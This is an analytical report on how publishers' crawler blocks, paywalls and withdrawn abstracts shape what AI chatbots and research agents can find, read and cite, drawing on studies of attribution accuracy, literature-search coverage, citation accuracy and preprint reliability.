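A publisher's decision to allow or block a crawler poorly predicted whether the chatbot could identify its articles. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to open. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, even though the publisher blocks Perplexity's crawlers. None of the publishers blocked Copilot, yet it declined more questions than any other chatbot. Ten publishers allowed Google-Extended, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer in the test. In an earlier test of ChatGPT alone, the Tow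 Center also found misattributed articles both from publishers that blocked OpenAI's crawlers and from publishers that allowed them.

The test measured attribution, which is a different skill from answering questions about the news. The researchers ran each query once and checked only robots.txt, so they would have missed active blocking. The models are also nearly two years old. The test is good evidence that a robots.txt rule didn't reliably keep an article out of chatbots' answers in early 2025, but it can't show whether blocking made those answers less accurate.

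### How blocked reporting still arrives

One route is syndication, in which another site republishes the article with permission. *USA Today* blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but in the Tow Center's test ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article. The agent gets most or all of the text this way, though it may credit the wrong outlet and miss the original publisher's later corrections. Unauthorised copies also turn up in chatbots' answers, and these may be incomplete or altered.

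Blocked reporting also spreads when other outlets quote or summarise it. Their versions usually keep the main finding but drop much of the supporting detail, such as the documents, the number of sources and the reporter's reservations. They can also make a claim look better supported than it is, because an agent that can't open the original may treat five rewrites of one newspaper's investigation as independent confirmation.

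A licensing deal can give an AI company the full text, but its chatbot may still fail to use it. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI. Search results provide the least text, typically a headline and a snippet.

These substitutes probably work best for national stories that many outlets cover. A local newspaper's report on a planning dispute may have no syndicated copy or rewrite, so if the paper blocks the agent, the agent may find nothing about the dispute.

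### Do agents end up with worse sources?

Zhou and colleagues examined both the news sites that stayed open to each AI company and the sites it sent people to, and found different patterns in the two. For the open sites, they averaged MBFC's factual ratings, weighting each site by its 2022 search traffic. As reliable outlets blocked access, the average worsened by less than half a point on a ten-point scale for ChatGPT and Perplexity. It stayed roughly flat for Gemini and Grok.

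Yet AI platforms sent their users to better-rated sites than search engines did. In 2025, between 62% and 71% of visits from AI platforms went to outlets with high or very high factual ratings, compared with 55% of visits from search engines. One reason is that AI platforms send a far larger share of their traffic to academic journals and organisations such as foundations. Perplexity's referrals became slightly less factual over time but remained better than those from search. These figures cover only the links people clicked, and an agent may have read many other pages.

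Zhou and colleagues also estimate where Perplexity's traffic went when a publisher blocked it. Most of it appeared to go to other outlets of similar size, and some to outlets of similar factual quality. When the share of similar-sized outlets blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, a site's own referrals from Perplexity rose by about 52%. This estimate may be too high. Large publishers blocked most often while Perplexity was growing, so if it was sending more people to large sites anyway, the method would count some of that growth as an effect of blocking. Low-quality outlets, however, gained no traffic when others like them blocked, which is reassuring.

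Blocking may narrow the range of sources more than it lowers their quality. In late 2022, Perplexity's traffic was about as concentrated as if it had been split equally among 38 sites. By the end of 2025, that number had fallen to 17. Blocking explains only part of this, because the sites still open to Perplexity became only a little more concentrated.

Blocking can also change the political mix of sites that AI can read. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the sites open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became more right-leaning on average as centrist and left-leaning outlets blocked access.

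### Are the answers less accurate?

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, almost double the rate a year earlier, and blames unreliable web sources. But according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most of the chatbots used to decline many questions about news and politics, and by 2025 they answered every prompt. A chatbot that answers more questions has more chances to be wrong, even if its sources stay the same. Gemini's false-claim rate rose from 7% to 17% while Claude's didn't change, which would be surprising if a general loss of reliable sources were the main cause.

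Blocking could also affect what a model learns in training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 versions of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models. The share of text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They didn't show that blocking caused the fall, and these outlets supplied very little of the text even in 2020. The share of text that met a standard for educational quality rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

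A newer test gives a more favourable picture of chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than search results did. The search engines' AI summaries did worse than search results. The comparison is approximate, because NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Still, websites seldom block ordinary search crawlers, so the chatbots would probably not have beaten search if AI blocking had badly damaged their answers.

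Neither test ran the same agent with and without the blocked sites, so neither isolates the effect of blocking. The most relevant evidence is indirect. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story. NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Blocking is therefore most likely to do harm on subjects that only a few reliable outlets have covered, where one outlet's block can remove most of the good reporting.

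## How much of the literature do agents miss when they lack access?

Measuring what an agent misses requires a complete list of the relevant papers. On most topics nobody has one, so readers can't count the papers an agent left out, even if they check the ones it cites. Al Kalbani and colleagues chose the Spanish plume because meteorologists had already made such a list by hand.

### A literature of known size

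David Schultz, a member of the team, had earlier led a review of how scientists use the term "Spanish plume". The reviewers searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies for that exact phrase, and kept 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. It is easy to check whether an article contains the phrase, so there is little room to argue about which ones belong on the list, and any that an agent fails to name counts as a miss.

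In late July and early August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave five tools the same prompt, to find as many articles as possible and provide evidence that each one contained the phrase. Codex found 42 of the 102 and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. The other three found far fewer, with 16 for Gemini Deep Research, 15 for Claude Code and 7 for Claude's web interface. Together the five tools found 57 and missed 45. The number missed could be lower, because Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16, and the team counted only the named ones.

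By using a known list, the team avoids the common shortcut of pooling everything the tools find and scoring each tool against the pool. The team cites a 2024 study by Jain and colleagues in which five language models each covered between 4% and 48% of their pooled references. Codex found 41% of the Spanish-plume articles on the full list, but it would have scored 74% (42 of 57) against a pool.

Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the plume only in passing and would matter little to a review of the subject. The other 18 discuss it at some length. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of those 18, so even the best one missed a third of them.

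Every article the five tools returned was already on the hand-made list, which suggests that the list is close to complete for the places they searched. In two of the search reports, though, real articles were listed under the wrong titles.

### The same agents with a library login

The team then tested access directly by running the same prompt twice in both Codex and Claude Code, once with browser cookies cleared and once after Al Kalbani had signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions. Signing in raised Codex's count from 42 articles to 82 and Claude Code's from 15 to 79. The gap between the agents shrank from 27 articles to 3, so most of the original gap probably came from differences in what they could access rather than in how well the models search.

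| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| On Wiley's platform (62) | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| From other publishers (40) | 21 | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Published from 2020 onward | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Online assistants start with the access shown in the "no login" columns. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the tool can by default use the public web and any files the user uploads. Users can also connect some subscription data services, but a connection doesn't override the provider's permissions. The page doesn't list a library login in the user's own browser as a source.

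### Where the losses fell

Wiley's journals account for 32 of the 40 articles that Codex gained by logging in, and 41 of the 64 that Claude Code gained. Much of this is due to one magazine, *Weather*, which Wiley publishes for the Royal Meteorological Society. It contains 35 of the 102 articles. The five tools found 13 of these between them in the first test, so 22 of the 45 articles that every tool missed were in *Weather*.

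Some of those losses had more to do with search than with paywalls. The tools found only 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, whose text Wiley's site shows only as a scanned image, but 7 of the 11 articles of the same age in other journals. Every PDF the team collected for its later tests contained machine-readable text, so an agent that had downloaded one of the old *Weather* articles could have read it. But a phrase search would not have shown the agent that the article was worth downloading.

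Coverage was much higher or lower for other Wiley journals than for *Weather*. The tools found all six articles in the *International Journal of Climatology* and none of the three in the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres*. With so few articles per journal, the percentages are only a rough guide, but they show that an agent's coverage can differ sharply between journals on the same platform.

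The choice of index mattered too. A search for the phrase returned 183 results in Google Scholar and 11 in Web of Science, which doesn't search the body of an article. Google Scholar's CAPTCHA stopped Claude Code after 15 results, and a Web of Science subscription would not have made up for the missing ones.

Claude Code also missed articles that anyone can read for free. All 11 American Meteorological Society articles on the list were free by 2026, but the society's website blocked Claude Code, which found none of them without the login. Codex, which the site did not block, found 8. If Claude Code would have found as many with the same access, it missed about 8 articles because of the block, equal to more than half of its total of 15.

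### How far the numbers carry

The login test doesn't show how much of the gain came from subscriptions. Signing in gave the agents paid content and also let them past some websites that had blocked them, and the team couldn't separate the two effects. The comparison of all five tools is even less rigorous because the team didn't control logins or browser settings. It shows what a user of each product got, not how well each model searches. For example, Claude Code and Claude's web interface ran on the same model but found 15 and 7 articles, respectively. All the tools were on entry-level paid plans, which limit how much searching the online assistants can do.

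Each tool also ran only once in each condition. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) audited four AI tools over sixteen runs and found that repeating the same search changed their results. The difference between Codex's 42 articles and ChatGPT's 40 is therefore too small to be meaningful. The gains of 40 and 64 articles are probably too large to be chance, especially since both agents gained.

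The exact-phrase search probably overstates what an agent would miss on an ordinary request, because most of these articles mention the plume only in the body. An agent asked for papers about a subject can often judge relevance from the title and abstract, which are free. However, Al Kalbani and colleagues cite a test by Wu and colleagues in which three language models, given ordinary requests, missed more than 60% of the relevant papers, close to the share Codex missed without a login.

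How much agents miss would also differ by subject. A third of this literature is in one magazine with an awkward archive. Agents would probably miss less on a topic in astrophysics, where four-fifths of papers are open.

Two other limits concern the models. Schultz's review came out more than a year before the tests, so it may have been in the models' training data, which would have helped them find more. Newer models have also been released since the tests. A better model may search more thoroughly for a free copy of a closed paper, but it would still lack a journal subscription.

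### Finding, opening and recognising

An agent's report can omit a paper because no search returned it, because the agent couldn't load the text, or because the agent judged it irrelevant. The Spanish-plume totals don't separate papers that the searches missed from papers that the agents couldn't open. The prompt asked for evidence of the phrase, so an agent that found a promising title but hit a paywall may have had to leave the article out.

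A smaller test does separate studies that the search missed from studies that the system found but couldn't retrieve. *AUTOSYNTHESIS* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out a whole meta-analysis, from the search to the pooled statistics. The team compared it with a published meta-analysis of seven studies on whether AI-written messages persuade people better than human-written ones. The system included five of the seven. Its search missed one of the others, and it found the last but couldn't retrieve the PDF. It also included a study that measured which messages people prefer rather than which persuade them. The team attributes this to a mistaken judgement of relevance.

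Seven studies are too few to tell how common each failure is, but the different causes need different fixes. Searching another database might have found the study that the system never saw, but it would have helped with the one without a PDF only if that database also held a copy.

Failures to open a page should at least appear in the agent's log. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), which announced the product, includes some of the agent's working notes. In one task, the notes record trouble with a page on the *Nature* website, a suspected block by the site and the option of looking for a cached copy.

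In another, the agent chose an article from the publisher MDPI after noting that it was "probably open access". The user had asked for open sources only, so this isn't evidence that the agent prefers them by default, but it shows that an agent can sort papers by likely access before it tries to open any. Closed papers that it skips at this point never appear in the log as failed requests, so an audit of the errors would miss them.

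An agent that finds nothing on a question can't tell whether nobody has studied it or whether the studies are out of reach. The agents in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* picked their problems and techniques from the papers they had collected. The paper acknowledges that literature the agents couldn't reach contributed nothing to the work, and that calling a result new means only that they didn't find it in what they could reach.

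Agents seem to recognise relevant papers more easily when they have the full text. In a later step, Al Kalbani's team gave Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents, all 102 articles as PDFs. All three correctly identified the 18 that discuss the plume at length, but they also classed between 40% (Claude Code) and 79% (Codex) of the articles that mention it only in passing as substantial. Such errors would add marginal papers to a review without losing the important ones.

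### When the agent has only abstracts

*LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) found many more missed papers in a system that never uses full texts. OLIVER gives a language model each paper's title and abstract and asks whether the paper meets a review's criteria. The study tested OLIVER on two psychiatric reviews that people had already screened by hand.

For a review of how many patients have early symptoms before psychosis begins, human reviewers narrowed 7,741 abstracts to 71 papers. Godhwani and Benrimoh had two models screen the same abstracts and included a paper if either model selected it. Together, the models kept 39 of the 71 papers. They missed 30 of the 55 closed-access papers but only 2 of the 16 open-access ones.

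OLIVER doesn't read the full text of these papers, so a paywall can't have blocked it. Godhwani and Benrimoh suggest that the models' training data was more likely to include the open papers than the closed ones. By this explanation, a model judges an abstract better when its training data included information about the paper, so closed access worsens the results before the search begins. Godhwani and Benrimoh didn't test what the models had retained from training, so this is a guess.

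Age is the obvious alternative. Old papers are more often closed, and their abstracts are shorter, averaging about 1,070 characters before 2000 and 1,620 in the 2010s. But the misses don't rise steadily with age:

| Published | Relevant papers | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| 2000–2009 | 25 | 15 (60%) |
| 2010–2020 | 22 | 7 (32%) |
| After 2020 | 2 | 0 |

The study doesn't report how many papers in each period were open. Age would explain the most of the gap between open and closed papers if all 16 open papers dated from 2010 or later, a period in which the models missed 7 of 24 papers. Even then, age alone would predict about five misses among the open papers, and there were two. So age probably explains part of the gap but not all of it, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

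The access labels are also imprecise, because Godhwani and Benrimoh looked up each paper's status in two databases that can overlook free copies. In their other review, they searched by hand for 12 papers marked as closed and found free versions of 8. They didn't do this check for the psychosis review. Such errors would be more likely to hide a real gap than to create a false one.

The same pair of models found all 63 relevant papers in the other review, on tracking mental health with phones and wearable devices. All 63 were published in 2010 or later, and at least 59 were free to read, so the result fits both explanations equally well. A good result on recent, open literature is also weak evidence of how a system will do on older, closed literature.

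### The "missing middle"

Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine argue in a Chronicle of Higher Education essay, *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), that AI-written reviews cite a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster from 2023 onward, with little in between. They blame publishers' paywalls. According to Academica's summary of the essay, *Gen AI’s production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research*, they worry that a review with this gap can't explain how the field developed, so it is a poor basis for new research.

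In the Spanish-plume list, the five tools found 21 of the 27 articles published from 2020 onward (78%), but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%). This supports one part of the claim, that the tools favour recent work over work from the middle period.

It is harder to say whether the tools also favour old work over work from the middle period, because only four of the articles date from before 1995. The tools found two of them, the 1968 paper that first described the mechanism and the 1986 paper that made the name popular. Both are the kind of foundational work that Poe and Dryer have in mind. But two out of four is the same rate as for the middle period, and finding one more or one fewer would have changed it to 75% or 25%.

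Older articles are less often open, so if paywalls were the only cause, an agent that can read only free papers should do worst on the oldest ones, not on those in the middle of the age range. If foundational works are an exception, the most likely reason is that later papers keep citing them, so they will have appeared many times in a model's training data and an agent can search for them by name.

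The login test gives some support to the paywall explanation. Codex found recent articles about twice as often as those from before 2000 without a login, but found both about equally often with one. Claude Code, with the same subscriptions, still found 93% of the recent articles and 39% of the older ones, which suggests that access was not its only problem with older work. However, the percentages imply that only 18 articles are from before 2000, so this difference between the agents comes from a handful of papers.

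Agents can also underuse papers they have already found. In the team's test of written syntheses, NotebookLM had access to all 102 articles but cited the oldest and newest more often than those in between. So if an AI-written review cites few papers from the middle of the period, readers can't conclude that the agent was unable to open them.

### Do AI-generated references favour open papers?

If agents miss closed papers, their reference lists should contain too many open ones. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten language models without web search for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser then looked up all 69,557 references in three scholarly databases and confirmed that 40,529 exist. Depending on the model, 77.3% to 91.8% of the confirmed references were open access, compared with 50–55% of the literature as a whole.

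A simple ratio shows how strong a preference this would be. If a fraction *s* of the references are open and a fraction *o* of the available papers are open, then the chance of a reference for an open paper, relative to a closed one, is

[*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)] ÷ [*o* ÷ (1 − *o*)]

With half the literature open, Naser's figures give a ratio of 3.4 for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, the model with the lowest open share, and 11 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the model with the highest.

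These ratios almost certainly overstate the effect of access. Naser's prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, and the models returned famous papers. The median number of citations ranged from about 360 to 1,130, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. Famous papers are probably more likely to have a free copy, so asking for them would raise the open share even if the models had no preference for open papers.

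The checking process skews the figures further. Naser failed to confirm half of the references in structural engineering, where papers appear mainly in subscription journals, and about a quarter of those in AI, where most work is available as free preprints. The confirmed references therefore over-represent AI research, while the 50–55% baseline describes the literature in general. A fair comparison would match each reference with papers of similar age, field and fame.

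Naser's result is about training, not what an agent can open. But what a model learned in training may affect an agent's searches, because an agent often begins by looking for work the model already knows. If that work is mostly open and highly cited, the search starts from an unrepresentative sample even when the agent has a library login.

For an agent that does search the web, there is a small count by the criminologist Andrew Wheeler. Wheeler, in *Deep research and open access*, asked Gemini's research tool how to measure stress in police officers and sorted the 77 sources in its report by hand:

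| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed, free to read | 39 |
| Peer-reviewed, abstract only | 10 |
| Reports from governments and think tanks | 23 |
| Blogs and company web pages | 5 |

About 80% of the peer-reviewed sources were free to read, which is near the bottom of Naser's range. All ten abstract-only papers came from ResearchGate, where a person who clicks through can read some articles in full. Wheeler counted them as abstract-only because he believes Google doesn't index those PDFs. He also warns that his quick count probably contains errors.

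Almost none of the sources in Gemini's report came from the major criminology journals. This could mean Gemini missed closed papers, but Wheeler didn't know this area of research well and couldn't say whether those journals had published anything relevant. Nobody has a list of what the report should have cited, so counting the sources Gemini used can't show what it missed.

Wheeler also looked at the web pages behind a ChatGPT report on gunshot detection, a subject he does know. Of 32 links, nine went to PubMed, a database that mainly holds abstracts, and five to The Trace, a news site about gun violence. Only two went directly to academic journals. Three went to researcher Eric Piza's personal website, where he shares his peer-reviewed papers.

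## Can an agent learn what closed papers say from open ones?

An agent that can't open a paper may still find out what it says, because other researchers describe it in papers the agent can read. If they do this often and accurately, paywalls matter less than the counts of missed papers suggest. Hook makes this argument in the most detail. A researcher with a subscription reads a closed article and cites it in an open-access one, usually with a few words about what it found. Any program that reads the open article then gets some of the closed one's content. Hook calls this "human mining", because people extract the content that text-mining software otherwise would.

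### How many closed papers have an open citation

Hook checked whether 86.5 million closed articles from 1945 to 2025 had been cited by open ones. Hook assumed that each closed article has one result worth citing and that a single open citation is enough to pass it on. Under those assumptions, the open literature contains the results of 44% of the closed articles. Another 14% are cited only by other closed articles, and 41% are not cited at all.

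Three quarters of cited closed articles, then, are cited by at least one open article. Hook uses the 14% to measure what is missing from the open literature, since a system that finds papers through citations will rarely find an uncited article. That seems too low, because an agent with a library login can find and read uncited articles by searching for their subjects. An agent without one can't read the body of those articles either, so for that agent the gap includes them too, and more than half of the closed literature has no open restatement.

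Recent work is better covered. Of all articles from 2020, 52% are open and another 27% have an open citation, which leaves about a fifth with neither. The median time for a closed article to get its first open citation has also fallen, from thirteen years for articles from 1990 to seven for 2000, three for 2010 and one for 2020. The first citation of any kind took one to two years throughout. Hook attributes this fall to the growth of open publishing. Part of it may be an artefact, though, if the medians cover only articles that already have an open citation. An article from 2020 had at most six years or so to get one before Hook took the data, so longer waits can't show up yet.

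*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues nearly the opposite, that a paper closed to machines is "public in name only" and that nobody builds on it. As a general claim, this is hard to reconcile with Hook's figures, at least for papers that other researchers cite. It may still be true of everything in a paper except its main result.

### Why 44% is an upper bound

A citation shows that a paper exists, and often little more. Suppose a fraction *q* of the open citations to a paper state the particular fact an agent needs. If the paper has *n* open citations and they are independent of one another, the chance that at least one states the fact is

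1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Hook's second assumption amounts to setting *q* at 1. If *q* is 0.1, one citation gives the agent a 10% chance of learning a given fact, and ten give it 65%. *q* may well be higher for a paper's main finding, but it may be close to zero for the number of patients who dropped out, and then even a hundred citations won't help much. Nobody has measured *q* across the literature. Hook read the citing sentences for only one paper and did not split the results by field or language, although fields that post preprints early probably do much better than others.

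Licence restrictions reduce *n*. If a developer uses only open articles whose licences permit commercial reuse, the agent keeps 79–88% of the closed articles with at least one open citation, depending on the year, but only 48–60% of those with ten or more. Hook concludes that such a tool finds nearly as many results, but about half as many restatements of each.

Two of Hook's choices work in the other direction. Only journal articles count as sources of open citations, so a free thesis or conference paper that describes a closed result adds nothing to the 44%. Articles that are free but unlicensed also count as closed, although an agent can often read them. I think these restrictions matter much less than the overestimate of what each citation conveys, which affects every article in the count.

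Hook works for Digital Science, which has a commercial interest in citation data because it owns Dimensions, the database behind these figures. The code and result tables are public, which makes the counts easier to check.

### What survived of one physics paper

Hook read the citations to a 2000 paper by Smith and colleagues, which reported the first composite material with both negative permittivity and negative permeability. Permittivity and permeability describe how a material responds to electric and magnetic fields. The paper is free to read but has no licence, so Hook counts it as closed. By the end of 2025, 2,066 open articles had cited it, which makes it a very favourable case for learning what a closed paper says from open ones.

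The early citing papers preserve the main result. According to one, Smith's team combined an array of split metal rings with an array of wires and showed for the first time that "left-handed" materials exist. According to another, the first samples let very little of the signal through. An agent could learn from such sentences what the team built, what it demonstrated and that other physicists disputed the interpretation, but not the frequency band, the geometry of the repeating unit or anything in the figures. It therefore could not tell an engineer how to build the material.

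Three citing papers, all published in the same journal in 2005, also introduced mistakes. Two credit the 2000 paper with demonstrating negative refraction, which a separate paper reported in 2001. Smith co-wrote one of those two, so even an author of the original can misdescribe what it showed. The third names the wrong authors in its text, though its reference leads to the right article. An agent that found the first two might reasonably but wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

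The earliest citing papers describe Smith's work most specifically, but 63 of the first 68 open ones were unlicensed copies on the preprint server arXiv. Later papers more often have a licence but tend to mention the work only as one example of its kind. A developer who avoids unlicensed text would therefore lose most of the useful sentences.

### How often citing sentences are wrong

Medical researchers have checked citing sentences against their sources since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 such studies, covering about 32,000 citations. They estimate that 16.9% of citations misreport the source in some way. In 8.0% of all citations the error is major, which usually means the source doesn't support the claim at all. In one minor error, a paper referred to "42 patients" when the source described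 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

These rates have not improved in four decades, and they vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas would expect a new study to find a total error rate between 5% and 46%. Mogull's *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (2017) had earlier estimated the rate at 14.5%. It also explains that still older reviews gave higher figures because they divided the number of errors by the number of references, although a paper often cites the same reference several times and can get it wrong more than once.

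At this error rate, an agent that relies on one citing sentence has about a one in twelve chance of repeating a claim that the closed paper doesn't support. The agent may also add errors of its own. In 5.3% of the citations checked, the cited source was itself only repeating the claim from another paper. Comparing several restatements should catch isolated mistakes, but not those that authors have copied from each other.

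### Preprints and manuscripts

A preprint is a better substitute than a restatement because it has the methods, tables and figures. However, preprints can stand in for few of the closed papers discussed so far, since Hook already counts an article with an archived copy as open. A preprint's usefulness depends on how closely it matches the published version.

*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared 184 biomedical preprints with their published versions. A main conclusion in the abstract changed distinctly in 17.2% of the COVID-19 papers and 7.2% of the others, but only one abstract contradicted its earlier version. About 23% of the papers gained or lost significant content in their figures. All of these preprints reached a journal quickly, so the sample probably leaves out those that reviewers sent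 back for major changes.

Results for clinical trials are more reassuring. In *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024) examined 109 trials of COVID-19 drugs and found that the preprint and journal article were fully consistent for 81. The estimated effect changed slightly in nine. Fourteen articles added an outcome that the preprint lacked and six dropped one, but no trial's overall conclusion changed. The team excluded 13 trials whose preprints gave only interim results. An agent reading one of those preprints would report numbers from an unfinished trial, so excluding them makes preprints look more reliable for this purpose than they are.

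Studies with looser criteria find more change. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi and colleagues, 2020) found altered results in 30% of 139 studies with more than one version, and altered abstract conclusions in 24%. Some of those changes were between successive preprints, and all date from the first months of the pandemic. Among 60 mpox studies in *An evaluation of the preprints* (2024), 73% changed some aspect of their methods before publication. So a preprint's conclusion is usually safe to use, but its details are less safe.

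Accepted manuscripts should be closer to the published article, because authors write them after peer review. Hook found that most archived copies are the version first submitted, so agents will find accepted manuscripts less often than preprints.

### Abstracts

For most closed papers, the abstract is the longest piece of the original that an agent can read. Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017), in *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, collected 17 studies of how well biomedical abstracts match the full reports, with a median inconsistency of 39%. That figure is misleading for this purpose. Eleven of the studies compared conference abstracts with papers that came out later, often after the researchers had collected more data. The other six compared an abstract with the text beneath it:

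| Articles checked | What counted as a problem | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| 264 in general medical journals | Data that differ from the text or don't appear in it | 18–68%, depending on the journal |
| 400 in psychology | Information or claims that differ from the text or don't appear in it | 13% |
| 243 in pharmacy | Any inaccuracy, omission or breach of the journal's format | 61% |
| 40 on spinal surgery | As for general medicine, or a relevant negative result left out | 75% |
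| 126 on diagnostic tests | Best results only, or stronger conclusions than the text | 23% |
| 72 trials with a non-significant main outcome | "Spin" in the conclusions, presenting the treatment too favourably | 58% |

The rates vary so much partly because the definitions do. A stray figure in a pharmacy abstract may not matter, but an exaggerated claim about a diagnostic test could. The articles are also old, dating from 1996 to 2010. Li and colleagues add that spin can be just as bad in the full text. Opening the paper doesn't remove the spin, but it lets an agent compare the conclusion with the results table.

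### Publishers have withdrawn abstracts

Agents often search by abstract, and large publishers have made that harder. OpenAlex, an index that many AI search tools use, removed the abstracts of Springer Nature's closed articles in November 2022 and began removing those of Elsevier's closed articles in November 2024 (Kramer, 2024, *More open abstracts?*). Casey Meyer of OpenAlex gave copyright and licensing as the reason for the first removal in a user-group thread that Augustyn (2023) started, *Springer-Nature journals missing abstracts?*.

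Kramer estimated that OpenAlex would lose up to 11.5 million abstracts because of the second. Before it, the index had abstracts for 82% of Elsevier's recent articles. By September 2025 the figure for articles from 2022 to 2024 was 22.5%, according to Library Learning Space's (2025) summary of an analysis by Tay. The change affected other tools too. In another thread, *Blogpost comparing abstract coverage in Crossref and OpenAlex* (2024), Tay reported that Elicit and Undermind had started showing notices that they couldn't display certain abstracts at the content owner's request.

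Neither withdrawal affected open-access articles, so both widen the gap between open and closed papers at the search stage, before any agent reaches a paywall. A closed paper without an abstract can match a query only on its title and a few keywords, and some systems exclude it entirely. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) describes a system that compares documents by their abstracts and has to exclude those without an English one. In May 2024, 45.5% of OpenAlex's records had no English abstract, although some of these were tables of contents, advertisements and other items that never had an abstract.

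Wiley, by contrast, began supplying abstracts in August 2023 to Crossref, the registry where publishers record their articles. By the end of that year, it had supplied them for 77% of its current articles, according to Crossref's *i4oa hall of fame 2023 edition*. Kramer found that, across all publishers, the share of current articles with an abstract in Crossref rose from 21% in September 2020 to 52% in October 2024.

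PubMed also remains a good source for biomedicine. *Invisible to humans, visible to machines* (2026) requested 4,000 biomedical abstracts from four services. PubMed and OpenAlex each had 99% of them. Crossref had 75% overall but none of the 360 from Elsevier. OpenAlex's coverage was probably this high despite the withdrawals because most of the sample was open access. One sign of this is that Crossref had 75% of the Springer Nature abstracts, and Kramer found that Springer Nature deposits them only for articles under the CC BY licence.

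An agent that already knows of a closed paper can usually read the abstract on the publisher's page, unless the site blocks the agent. Webster (2026), in *Scholarly AI Search Shortcomings and the Need for Better Metadata*, suggests a compromise: publishers would let search tools index information derived from the full text but keep the article behind the paywall. This would help agents find closed papers, but they still couldn't read them.

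### Which questions need the full paper

Open substitutes for a closed paper, such as its abstract, do well at conveying its main finding. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) had two language models write plain-language summaries of biomedical papers, and the summaries scored higher when the models saw only the abstract. This is an easy test for abstracts, because a lay summary needs little beyond the main finding.

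*Affinage* (2026) set a harder test. Its system reads abstracts to describe what each gene does. Its developers repeated the work for 100 genes, using the full texts they could get, which covered about 46% of the cited papers. On the 76 genes they could compare, full texts yielded 16% more findings but cost about fifteen times as much to read. When another AI model compared the descriptions, those based on full text won 20 times, lost 24 times and tied 33 times. That model rated each description as a whole, so the extra findings may still matter to someone who needs one of them.

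Methods are harder to learn about from open text. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) found the use of AI methods in 7.6% of a set of papers when it searched the full texts, but in only 2.1% when it searched the abstracts. An agent with only the abstracts would have understated the use of AI more than threefold. Citing sentences are unlikely to supply the missing information, because authors seldom describe another team's procedure unless they are copying or criticising it. Caveats are hard to recover too, and Hook lists them with methods and failed approaches as things that tend to stay behind the paywall.

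With null results, there is a further risk that the substitute will suggest a positive finding. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (2025) examined 66 allergy and immunology trials with non-significant outcomes and found spin in the title or abstract of 35 (53%), close to the rate in the older trials above. Such an abstract typically plays down the failed main outcome and emphasises a secondary one that looks better. An agent that reads only the abstract may count the trial as a success, and a citing author who made the same mistake will have repeated it in the open literature.

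Restatements are the weakest substitute for exact values. A citing author might repeat a headline percentage but has little reason to give the standard error or the size of each group, which a meta-analysis needs. Abstracts give some of these numbers, and the table lists their error rates. A preprint usually gives them all. In Davidson and colleagues' trials, the numbers seldom changed much between preprint and publication if the preprint reported the finished trial.

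## When does unread literature change a conclusion?

Abstracts, preprints and citing sentences replace only part of a closed paper, so an agent without a subscription usually works from an incomplete set of studies. Its conclusion can still be right. The risk of error depends on how much is missing, how much the missing findings differ from the available ones, and what kind of conclusion the agent draws.

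### The error of an open-only average

Suppose an agent wants the average effect of a treatment and can read a fraction *p* of the studies. If the readable studies average *m*<sub>open</sub> and the others average *m*<sub>closed</sub>, the average of the whole literature is

*p* × *m*<sub>open</sub> + (1 − *p*) × *m*<sub>closed</sub>

An agent that reports *m*<sub>open</sub> instead makes an error of

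(1 − *p*) × (*m*<sub>open</sub> − *m*<sub>closed</sub>)

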